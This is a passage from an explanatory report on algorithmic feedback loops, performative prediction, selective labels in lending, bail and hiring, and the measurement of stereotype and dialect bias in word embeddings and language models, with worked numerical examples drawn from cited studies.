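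Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an online platform that decides which of 1,000 users to show an item. In the sampling loop, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The platform began with 504 members of the less interested group and had 89 after 10,000 steps. Speech-recognition products can lose non-native speakers in this way, because people whose speech the product gets wrong stop using it, and the developer then receives even fewer recordings of their accents.

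The feature loop had the opposite effect. Two groups were equally interested in the item, but the platform's measure of interest, the share of relevant recommendations a user had clicked, started out too low for one of them. As users responded to new recommendations, their clicks corrected the measure, and the bias had practically disappeared after 50,000 steps. The loop helped because it kept adding accurate data about the group whose measured interest was too low. A borrower with an undeservedly low credit score can benefit in the same way, but only if a lender grants the loan.

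The model loop, the kind in the urn, gave a mixed result. The platform learned about users' interest in the item only when it showed it to them. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other group much longer. They eventually improved because random measurement errors occasionally led the platform to show the item to members of that group.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

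The outcome loop is especially hard to detect because the records it produces are accurate. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If the applicant then defaults, the label is correct and the forecast looks right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

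"Performative Prediction" treats the data as a consequence of the model. Ordinary training looks for the settings, written θ, that give the lowest average error on a fixed collection of cases. In performative prediction, each choice of θ produces its own collection, D(θ), when a bank, for example, acts on the model's predictions. A model is "performatively stable" if it has the lowest average error of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

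Perdomo and colleagues work this out for a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a bank. Suppose that at a standard interest rate 60% of borrowers in one district and 40% in another would miss a payment. The bank sets its interest rates by its predictions, and each percentage point that a prediction lies above or below 50% pushes the actual rate of missed payments 0.3 points in the same direction. If *d* is the distance of the two predictions from 50%, the next round of data gives

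new *d* = 10 + 0.3 × *d*

The bank first predicts 60% and 40%, so *d* is 10. Once it prices its loans accordingly, 63% and 37% of borrowers miss a payment. It retrains on those figures, changes its prices, and gets 63.9% and 36.1%. The process settles at 64.3% and 35.7%, where the predictions match the outcomes, so retraining changes nothing and an auditor who compared the two would find no error. The bank's pricing has widened the gap between the districts from 20 points to nearly 29.

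Stable predictions also don't necessarily have the lowest possible error once the effects of the predictions are included. In this example, predicting 75% and 25% gives the lowest average squared error, even though the actual rates would be 67.5% and 32.5%. These predictions overstate the difference between the districts, but they also push the actual rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when their rate is further from 50%. A developer who looked only for accuracy after deployment would therefore choose a model that widens the gap to 35 points. The numbers are artificial, but the example shows that a system can become more accurate by making people more predictable.

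Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Without those conditions, it may never converge. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions that influence their own outcomes can agree perfectly with the observed rates and still explain none of the variation between people.

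Some predictions are made to help prevent the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of forecasting a medical condition. If a hospital treats the patients a model flags as high-risk and they stay well, its records will show high-risk patients with good outcomes. A model retrained on those records without information about the treatment could rate such patients as low-risk, and the hospital might stop treating them. Patrols could likewise deter crime in the places they visit, an effect the urn model leaves out.

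Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, argues that a hiring model can help produce data that seem to confirm its predictions. People from marginalized groups are less likely to get credit or promotion at a company that is hostile to them, so a model trained on the company's records learns to predict that they are unlikely to succeed. The company then hires fewer of them, and its later records show the same pattern. Gebru does not measure this effect. A test would have to separate the effect of the workplace from differences between the people hired, which is impossible with the company's records alone.

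Loops of this kind are older than machine learning. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) cites the American housing maps of the 1930s, which discriminated against minority districts, especially Black and Jewish ones. Governments and banks probably used the maps to decide which neighbourhoods should get loans. That limited Black home ownership and widened the income gap between Black and white households.

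### Models that learn from their own output

A model can also reinforce its own guesses without affecting anyone, if its developers use those guesses as training data. They may do this deliberately because labelling images by hand is expensive. A developer might label 500 images, train a model on them, and use the model to label thousands more. The model then trains on its own labels, called pseudo-labels, alongside the hand-made ones. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for when a model fits its own wrong labels, becoming more certain of them and harder to correct.

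In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, simple pseudo-labelling with 500 real labels got 52.44% of the test images wrong. The model trained on batches of 100 images, of which only about one had a real label. Guaranteeing at least 16 real labels in each batch reduced the error to 35.08%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, makes the model less confident. It reduced the error to 32.10% on its own, and the two methods together reduced it to 13.68%. With 4,000 real labels, simple pseudo-labelling had an error of only 11.40%, so the model's mistakes did the most damage when it had few real labels.

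Pseudo-labelling happens within one training run, but a similar process can run from one model to the next. Some of the text and images that developers collect from the internet now come from earlier models. Wyllie and colleagues simulated chains of models, each of which learned at least partly from its predecessor's output. In experiments on CelebA, a collection of face images, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Chains of image generators drifted towards the majority, and groups could be disadvantaged even when the original data was unbiased. Chains of classifiers caused similar harm when only the labels came from earlier models.

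Whether a model's output exaggerates a pattern in its training data depends partly on how the model chooses among possible outputs. Suppose a model is trained on biographies in which 80% of the nurses are women. If it makes 80% of the nurses it invents women, it preserves that proportion, but if it always picks the most likely option, all of them will be women. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found that amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. For much the same reason, the loan office amplified its old bias when it used its scores as a cut-off, while a lottery did not amplify it.

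Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this kind of loop on a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion adjustable weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write its own version of each biography from the human-written opening, and trained it on the results. They repeated this five times. After each round, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician.

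Proskurina and colleagues measured bias mainly by how much the model's success at recognizing a profession differed between men and women who practised it. This gap rose from 13.18 after training on the human biographies to 19.38 after five rounds. It moved further in favour of women for nurses and further in favour of men for professors. Meanwhile the model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. Developers use perplexity to monitor training, so the researchers warn that bias can grow while a standard measure improves.

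That warning is sound, but the improvement in perplexity is less surprising than it looks. Perplexity was measured on each round's training text, which was increasingly the model's own writing and therefore easier for it to predict. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did get worse, falling from 42.14% to 32.08% by the end. The best evidence that bias appears before this decline comes from the first round, when the gap score had already risen to 15.84 but the MMLU score had barely changed.

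The results also depended on how the model wrote its biographies. When it worked from three human examples instead of a human opening, the gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round but fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the model recognized fewer professions, and its MMLU score was 24.63%, about what random guessing gets on a test with four options. Random guesses don't differ between men and women, so the gap can also shrink because the model has become less accurate.

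In a variation, Proskurina and colleagues started each round from a fresh copy of the model and carried over only the generated text. The gap score still rose, to 17.92 with human openings and 18.90 with human examples, so the text alone can pass the bias on. All these results come from one small model and one set of English biographies, and larger models may behave differently.

The remedies that have worked so far all bring in information that the model did not produce. Arazo and colleagues kept real labels in every batch. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping enough human-written text prevented or slowed the general decline in quality. Wyllie and colleagues reduced disparities between groups by making each training batch representative of those groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

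## How can a system learn about the people it turns away?

Lenders see outcomes only for the people they accept, and other decision-makers face similar limits. Judges learn whether a defendant returns to court only if they release him, and doctors may learn whether a patient has a disease only if they order the test. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Because earlier decisions affect whose outcomes are recorded, the people in the data are not a random sample of those the system will have to judge.

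The missing outcomes can far outnumber the recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a set of 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub refused 337,277 of them and granted 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. The records alone can't rule out either extreme, though neither is plausible.

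### Why a mistaken refusal leaves no trace

Suppose a lender gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 3 when one defaults. If a share *p* of borrowers repay, the average gain per loan is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

Lending therefore breaks even at a repayment rate of 75%. The lender has made ten loans to people from one group, and seven were repaid. At a repayment rate of 70%, the lender would lose 0.2 units per loan, so the system stops lending to the group.

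Ten loans are very little evidence. If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, there is still about a 32% chance that seven or fewer of the first ten borrowers will repay. If the lender then stops lending to the group, it gives up an average of 0.2 units per loan, or 400 units a year with 2,000 applicants a year. It never discovers this, because it makes no more loans that could raise its estimate.

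When early luck makes a group look better at repaying than it is, the lender eventually finds out. If the true rate is 70% but eight of the first ten borrowers repay, the lender keeps lending and discovers the mistake after a year of losses. Groups that the system wrongly excludes stay excluded because the lender gets no new evidence about them. Small minorities are most at risk of this exclusion, since a lender is more likely to start with only a handful of their records.

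Testing the model on the lender's own borrowers won't expose the error either. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the applicants it had accepted. Tests on accepted applicants suggested that only 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad. On a representative sample of new applicants, the figure was 21%. The simulated market was harsh, with only 30% of applicants being good risks, but testing on accepted applicants generally makes a model look better than it is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented a credit model's fairness as well as its accuracy.

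Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone accepted has a good outcome. Each retraining then favours the most extreme model available, regardless of what is true of the people rejected.

### Paying for the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. If the lender in the example approves 400 of the group's 2,000 applicants by lottery, it can estimate their repayment rate to within about four percentage points, enough to tell 70% from 80%. If the pessimistic belief is right, the trial costs 400 × 0.2 = 80 units. If the true rate is 80%, the trial earns 80 units, and the lender can then earn 400 a year by lending to the group.

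The trial can be worthwhile even if the lender is pessimistic. Suppose the lender thinks the rate is either 70% or 80%, and counts only the trial and the following year. It gains 480 units if the rate is 80% and loses 80 if it is 70%, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of the higher rate is more than one in seven. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studied how strict a decision-maker should be while it is still learning. If the decision-maker ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is a cut-off that starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

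Random approval requires few assumptions. The selection has to be truly random, and future applicants have to resemble those in the trial. But it is as likely to give loans to applicants the lender already understands as to those the lender knows little about.

An exploration bonus directs the experiments towards uncertain cases by adding something to an applicant's score when the prediction rests on thin evidence. Mathematicians call this kind of trade-off a bandit problem, after the slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing them. In a simple version, the lender judges each group by the top of the 95% confidence interval around its repayment rate:

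score = estimated rate + 1.96 × standard error

After seven repayments from ten loans, the standard error is 14.5 points, so the score is 98% and the lender keeps lending. If 70% of borrowers continue to repay, the score falls to 79% after 100 loans and below 75% after about 320. By then the lender has lost roughly 60 units and has good reason to stop. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate rises as the bonus shrinks, and the lender keeps lending even without the bonus.

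This works only if the model estimates its own uncertainty accurately and outcomes arrive quickly enough to guide the next decisions. A lender that offers five-year loans may have approved thousands of people before it knows whether the first hundred repaid.

### Learning from decisions already made

Past decisions sometimes vary enough that no new experiment is needed. Suppose a lender used to approve half of the applicants with steady jobs and one in ten of those with irregular incomes. An analyst can count each approved applicant from the first group twice and each from the second ten times, so that together they represent everyone who applied. The repair for the urn model of policing used the same principle.

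Weighting assumes that the files contain everything that influenced the decisions. If loan officers chose their one in ten after a reassuring phone call that nobody recorded, those borrowers were probably better risks than the other nine, and the weighted estimate will be too high. Like the policing repair, weighting requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives single estimates of accuracy and fairness under these two assumptions. When a judge may have seen information that the algorithm lacks, the paper gives only a range, and only for some measures of error.

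Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method, called contraction, that can cope with such hidden information by using the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. For example, two judges might each receive 100 defendants at random, with the lenient judge releasing 90 and the strict judge releasing 60. A model then ranks the 90 people the lenient judge released, and the analyst removes the 30 it rates as riskiest, leaving 60 people whose outcomes are on record. If six of them failed to return to court, compared with nine of the 60 released by the strict judge, the model did better at the same release rate.

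With contraction, the analyst doesn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. But the judges must receive similar cases, which is why random assignment matters. The method also provides no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. If those ten include everyone from a particular group, contraction can't show whether the judge was wrong about them.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used comparisons of this kind to study bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Using simulations on past cases, they estimated that releasing defendants according to a model's predictions could cut crime, which they defined to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

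### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders have long tried a cheaper approach called reject inference, which estimates the missing labels. The crudest version assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Other versions label refused applicants using a model trained on accepted ones, which carries the same danger as training on pseudo-labels.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check these methods unusually well because the online lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. They measured how often a model rated a defaulter as riskier than a borrower who repaid, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained without refused applicants scored 79.8%. Treating them all as defaulters reduced the score to 66.8%. Their own method, which adds labels only for selected refused applicants and is designed to limit the spread of errors, scored 81.7%. They concluded that reject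 inference has only modest potential.

The researchers found it easier to estimate how well a model works than to improve it. They gave each refused applicant a probability of default, drew possible outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averaged the model's performance over accepted and refused applicants together. This reduced the typical error in the estimated score from 12.3 percentage points to 1.1. They calculated that using the better estimates to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%.

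The probabilities may come from the lender's current model, so a false belief about an excluded group can carry over into the test. In simulations, the method still worked better than ignoring refused applicants, even when the probabilities were badly wrong. It is therefore a sensible way to forecast losses across a whole loan book, but its results are weak evidence that the lender is right about a particular group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in missing outcomes in a similar way to compare how groups fare, so the same caution applies.

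### An exploration bonus for job applicants

Companies can experiment relatively cheaply with whom they interview. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire.

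The researchers trained a model on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whom the company would hire. They used two versions of it to choose among the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The ordinary version picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus that was larger for applicants whose combination of education, experience and demographic characteristics was unusual in the data so far. Both started from the same predictions, chose as many people as the recruiters had, and updated after every 100 applicants.

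| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share hired, or estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model greatly improved on the recruiters' hiring rate but cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The model with the bonus more than doubled that share and kept most of the improvement in hiring rate. Its estimated hiring rate was five percentage points below the ordinary model's, which is a rough measure of how much exploration lowered the rate, although the gap was not statistically reliable over time.

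The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. The researchers estimated the rates by weighting the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method assumes that recruiters were not acting on useful information missing from the data. Applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, so if recruiters had been using such information, the stricter ones should have picked better candidates, but they did not. Among people who were interviewed, the models' scores also predicted who got the job, while a score based on the recruiters' preferences did not.

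Part of the gain in diversity came from using race, ethnicity and gender directly. When the model did not use them, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate declined slightly. The researchers also tried the ordinary model with a quota that matched the applicant pool, and only about 10% of its choices would have been hired. But the quota forced the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic person from every batch of 100 applicants, however strong or weak the candidates were, so the result is stronger evidence against rigid quotas than against quotas in general.

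The study is less conclusive about learning. Because it used old records, each model could update only on the applicants it chose whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If a model chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, the model could update on only those five. Li and colleagues found no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months. The study therefore shows that the bonus led to more Black and Hispanic applicants being selected for interviews, but not that exploration corrected a false belief.

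The evidence that exploration can correct a model's estimates comes from a simulation in which the researchers steadily raised the quality of Black applicants. The model with the exploration bonus learned of the change much sooner than the ordinary model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so got little data about them. When the researchers instead lowered the quality of a minority group's applicants, the model with the bonus selected far fewer of them. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal test would randomly assign screening methods at a real company.

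### Who bears the risk

A failed trial loses the lender 80 units and can also harm borrowers. If 70% of the 400 borrowers repay, the other 120 default and may be left with debts and damaged credit records. They belong to the group the trial was supposed to help. But if the true repayment rate is 80%, refusing everyone turns away 1,600 people a year who would have repaid, and the harm to them does not appear in the lender's accounts.

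A lender can take on more of the risk by starting with small loans, or by writing off failed trial loans without reporting them to credit agencies. Small loans are safer for borrowers but give weaker evidence about large ones. A lender may also pay for an experiment and then lose the good borrowers it finds to rivals who can see their new credit records. Sharing the cost among lenders, or having a public body cover losses, would reduce that problem.

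An unsuccessful interview does much less harm, but when the number of places is fixed, giving one to an unusual candidate takes it from someone else. Li and colleagues add that a company may benefit from finding candidates its competitors overlook, but that this advantage could shrink if every company explored in the same way.

Random decisions are much harder to defend in bail cases. The court learns how a defendant behaves after release only by releasing him, so exploration means releasing people it considers dangerous and endangering strangers who never agreed to the experiment. A child protection agency likewise cannot leave children in homes it believes are violent just to test its predictions.

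Officials can still learn from existing differences between decision-makers, as in contraction. They can also randomize a safer decision. For example, an agency could send social workers to a random sample of the families its model rates as low-risk, which would uncover abuse the model had missed. Some innocent families would face an intrusive visit, and the agency still wouldn't learn whether the children it had removed would have been safe at home. Randomizing only cases close to the cut-off is also safer, but it provides no evidence about a group that the model places far below the cut-off.

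### When the outcome itself is prejudiced

Exploration reveals the recorded outcome for people the system would otherwise reject, but collecting more outcomes won't help if the label is badly chosen. In the hiring study, managers decided whom to hire, so Li and colleagues describe their results as improvements by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only a few hundred workers, and those ratings could also reflect managers' prejudice.

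Suppose 80% of the people an employer hires from one group do good work, but supervisors wrongly fail one in eight of them. The recorded success rate is then 70%. If the employer hires 400 people from the group as an experiment, its estimate will settle near 70%, and the employer will be more confident in the wrong figure than before.

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022) analyse this problem in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*. An ordinary exploration method keeps choosing the wrong option if the evaluations are biased against the group that contains the best option and the option with the best evaluations belongs to the other group. Its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of decisions. To avoid this, the method has to estimate the bias and correct the evaluations for it.

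That estimate needs outside information. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (2019) assumes that the true average outcome is the same in both groups, so any remaining difference in the recorded averages must be bias. Adjusting for that difference would correct the employer's figures if 80% of the other group also did good work. If the true averages differ, however, the adjustment will be the wrong size.

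The same paper gives an example in which a loan's down payment is a biased measure for one group but final repayment is not. The lender can wait for the final repayments and measure the bias directly. An employer that has only its supervisors' ratings would first need a better label, perhaps marks that independent assessors give to samples of work without knowing who produced them.

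## What stereotypes do language models learn from text?

When a language model assesses an application without any past files, it relies largely on associations it learned by predicting text. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model makes fewer errors by giving "she" a higher probability after "nurse". The model learns this pattern whether it comes from who works in nursing, the prejudices of writers, or both.

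### Measuring associations between words

Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a point in a space that typically has 300 dimensions. Training places words that tend to appear in similar contexts near each other. Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two words in the same direction from the centre of the space and 0 for two at right angles.

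Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to embeddings. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys, and they tend to be faster when concepts they associate with each other share a key. An embedding has no reaction times, so the adapted test uses cosine similarity. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, it calculates

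*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*

It then compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*:

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across all the target words

Suppose *X* contains "programmer" and "engineer", *Y* contains "teacher" and "nurse", and the attributes are male and female words.

| Word | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | *s* |
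|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| teacher | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation is 0.158, so *d* is 0.30 / 0.158, or 1.9. The highest possible value for two sets of equal size is 2. *d* measures how cleanly the two sets separate. It would still be 1.9 if all four values of *s* were ten times smaller, so a large *d* can come from tiny differences in similarity.

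Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a widely used embedding trained on web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.50. The original experiment on people had an effect size of 1.35, but the two figures are not comparable because the first depends on variation between words and the second on variation between people. The embedding also linked men's names with careers and women's names with family.

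Some of its associations were accurate. Occupations that employ more women, according to official American statistics, were closer to female words. But an accurate association can still be a poor basis for judging one applicant, just as Eastside's average default rate is a poor basis for judging a borrower who has never missed a payment.

### What post-training changes

Word embeddings give each word one fixed position, while current language models compute a new representation of a word in every context. Companies often keep these representations private, so outside researchers have to study a model's answers instead, which post-training has changed.

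In a common form of post-training, people pick the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Since most people mark down openly racist or sexist answers, the language model learns to avoid them.

Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, from implicit associations, which show up only in indirect tests. Researchers test a language model for explicit attitudes by asking it about a group openly, and for implicit associations by asking it about something else and checking whether its answers still vary with the group.

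By 2024, leading models did well on explicit tests of bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions about people from different groups, with too little information to answer them. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In earlier research that they cite, GPT-4 also largely refused to agree with stereotypes, such as that women are bad managers.

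### Sorting words and choosing between people

Bai and colleagues then gave indirect tests to eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The tests used 33,600 different prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

The first test gives a model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asks it to write one label after each word. The score is

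(share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

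Across the eight models, the average score showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, all except those about names of Asian and Hispanic origin. The bias usually matched the stereotype, but for sexual orientation it was positive. The bias was strongest for race, but some of that may come from the word "black", which also describes bad moods and bad days in English. The models showed a smaller bias when the test used names of African origin instead.

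In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people, such as a married couple called Julia and Ben, and decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another version, it matches a Black and a white candidate to jobs as a secretary and an executive. The models refused about 20% of these requests but never refused to sort words.

When the models did answer, they showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, usually against the marginalized group, although they favoured gay candidates. Bai and colleagues report the overall result only as a test statistic, *t* = 36.25 for about 26,500 decisions. If each decision counts as either for or against the marginalized group, roughly 61% went against it, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. This bias is moderate, and much weaker than GPT-4's sorting of "black" and "white" might suggest.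 Larger models had stronger word associations, but their decisions were not consistently more biased.

Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4 one person at a time and asked for a yes or no, instead of having it compare two people. It approved favourable assignments for 97% of people from marginalized groups and 93% of others. But it still approved unfavourable assignments more often for people from marginalized groups (85%) than for others (59%).

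A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern, as the loan office's cut-off did with its scores. A model that rated Ben 7.1 out of 10 for the management workshop and Julia 7.0 would approve both if asked about them separately, but would pick Ben every time if it could choose only one. Employers mostly use software to choose among applicants, so testing a model on one applicant at a time can miss the bias that matters to them.

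### Judging people by their dialect

Names and words like "black" identify a group fairly openly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) removed those cues in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and were the first to demonstrate dialect prejudice in language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently often write about different things.

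The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. For matched tweets, the association of an adjective *x* with the dialect is the average over all pairs of

log [probability of *x* after the African American English version / probability of *x* after the standard version]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

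They tested 12 models: several sizes of the older GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly with the dialect resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that American students chose in a 1933 study, but were even more negative. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain the result.

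The models were also less likely to match speakers of African American English with prestigious jobs. For every model, the jobs least associated with the dialect were ones that require a degree, such as professor or economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard.

In a hypothetical trial, the only evidence the models received was one of the tweets, none of which had anything to do with a crime. The researchers counted whichever verdict the tweet made more likely than it was without one. That verdict was conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence, it was death for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. These figures are therefore not the rates at which a model would convict or condemn real defendants. The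 gap shows that dialect alone can push a verdict in one direction, but not how far it would do so in a case with real evidence.

Hofmann and colleagues examined post-training by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with Black people when the prompt named their race, and with speakers of the dialect when the prompt only quoted it.

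| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the race | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Quotes the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The researchers conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differed in more than their feedback training. The dialect prejudice also changed little, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback made it worse. The gap between the two kinds of answer grew because the open answers became much more positive. A developer who checked only the open answers would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

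### Side-by-side comparison and stated identity

Two studies from June 2026 extended this work to newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

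When the models rated the tweets separately, standard English got better scores on nearly every trait, but most of the differences were small or moderate. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for articulation and negligible for determination. Showing both tweets together widened most of the gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' result for GPT-4, but side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama.

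The largest gaps in the separate ratings were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are close to judgements about the writing itself. The models may therefore be penalizing informal English as well as stereotyping its speakers. A low score on a covering letter would harm the applicant in either case.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect often widened the gap, particularly in side-by-side comparisons, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race without quoting anyone, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet that the model could read. Post-training could easily make a model polite about Black people in general without changing how it rates a particular piece of writing.

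In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) studied how models treat the person asking for help. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, such as a Black or white man who works as a sales executive. Others stated no identity but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

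Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Those prompts differed by only one word, so the evidence that stated race had an effect is good. When the instruction was in African American English, the refusal rate was close to zero. But the answers to users who wrote in dialect had a slightly more negative tone, which Haq and Saldías attribute to safety training that responds to explicit words for identity but not to dialect.

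That explanation is less certain than the result. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy or declined outright, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The prompts with a stated identity were also longer and more conversational than the plain English one, which could have confused the model about what it had to complete. The study also used only one invented instruction for each dialect, so the result may depend on that wording.

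Neither of these studies tested any of the strongest models available in late 2026. They show that dialect effects persisted after GPT-4, but not how large the effects are in the leading models employers can now use.

### Where the dialect effect comes from

Hofmann and colleagues suspect that language models learn prejudice against speakers of African American English from their training text. The web contains parodies of the dialect, and developers who filter out open racism have no comparable filter for contempt expressed through dialect.

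Filtering training text may itself do harm. Haq and Saldías cite research by Deas and colleagues, who found that automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. If the filters remove ordinary conversation and leave some parodies of the dialect, a model will learn a distorted picture of the people who use it.

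Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but had stronger negative associations with it. If those associations came only from difficulty processing the dialect, they should have weakened as the models got better at predicting it.

Reward models may preserve or strengthen the prejudice during post-training. Haq and Saldías also cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower than texts in standard English. A language model trained on those scores would learn to treat the dialect as a flaw. But GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed the prejudice without any training on human feedback, so reward models cannot be its original source.

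To measure how much each stage contributes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the filters, then repeat post-training with a reward model that scores both dialects equally. The existing studies examine the stages separately, so they identify plausible causes without showing which matters most.

### Does an association predict a decision?

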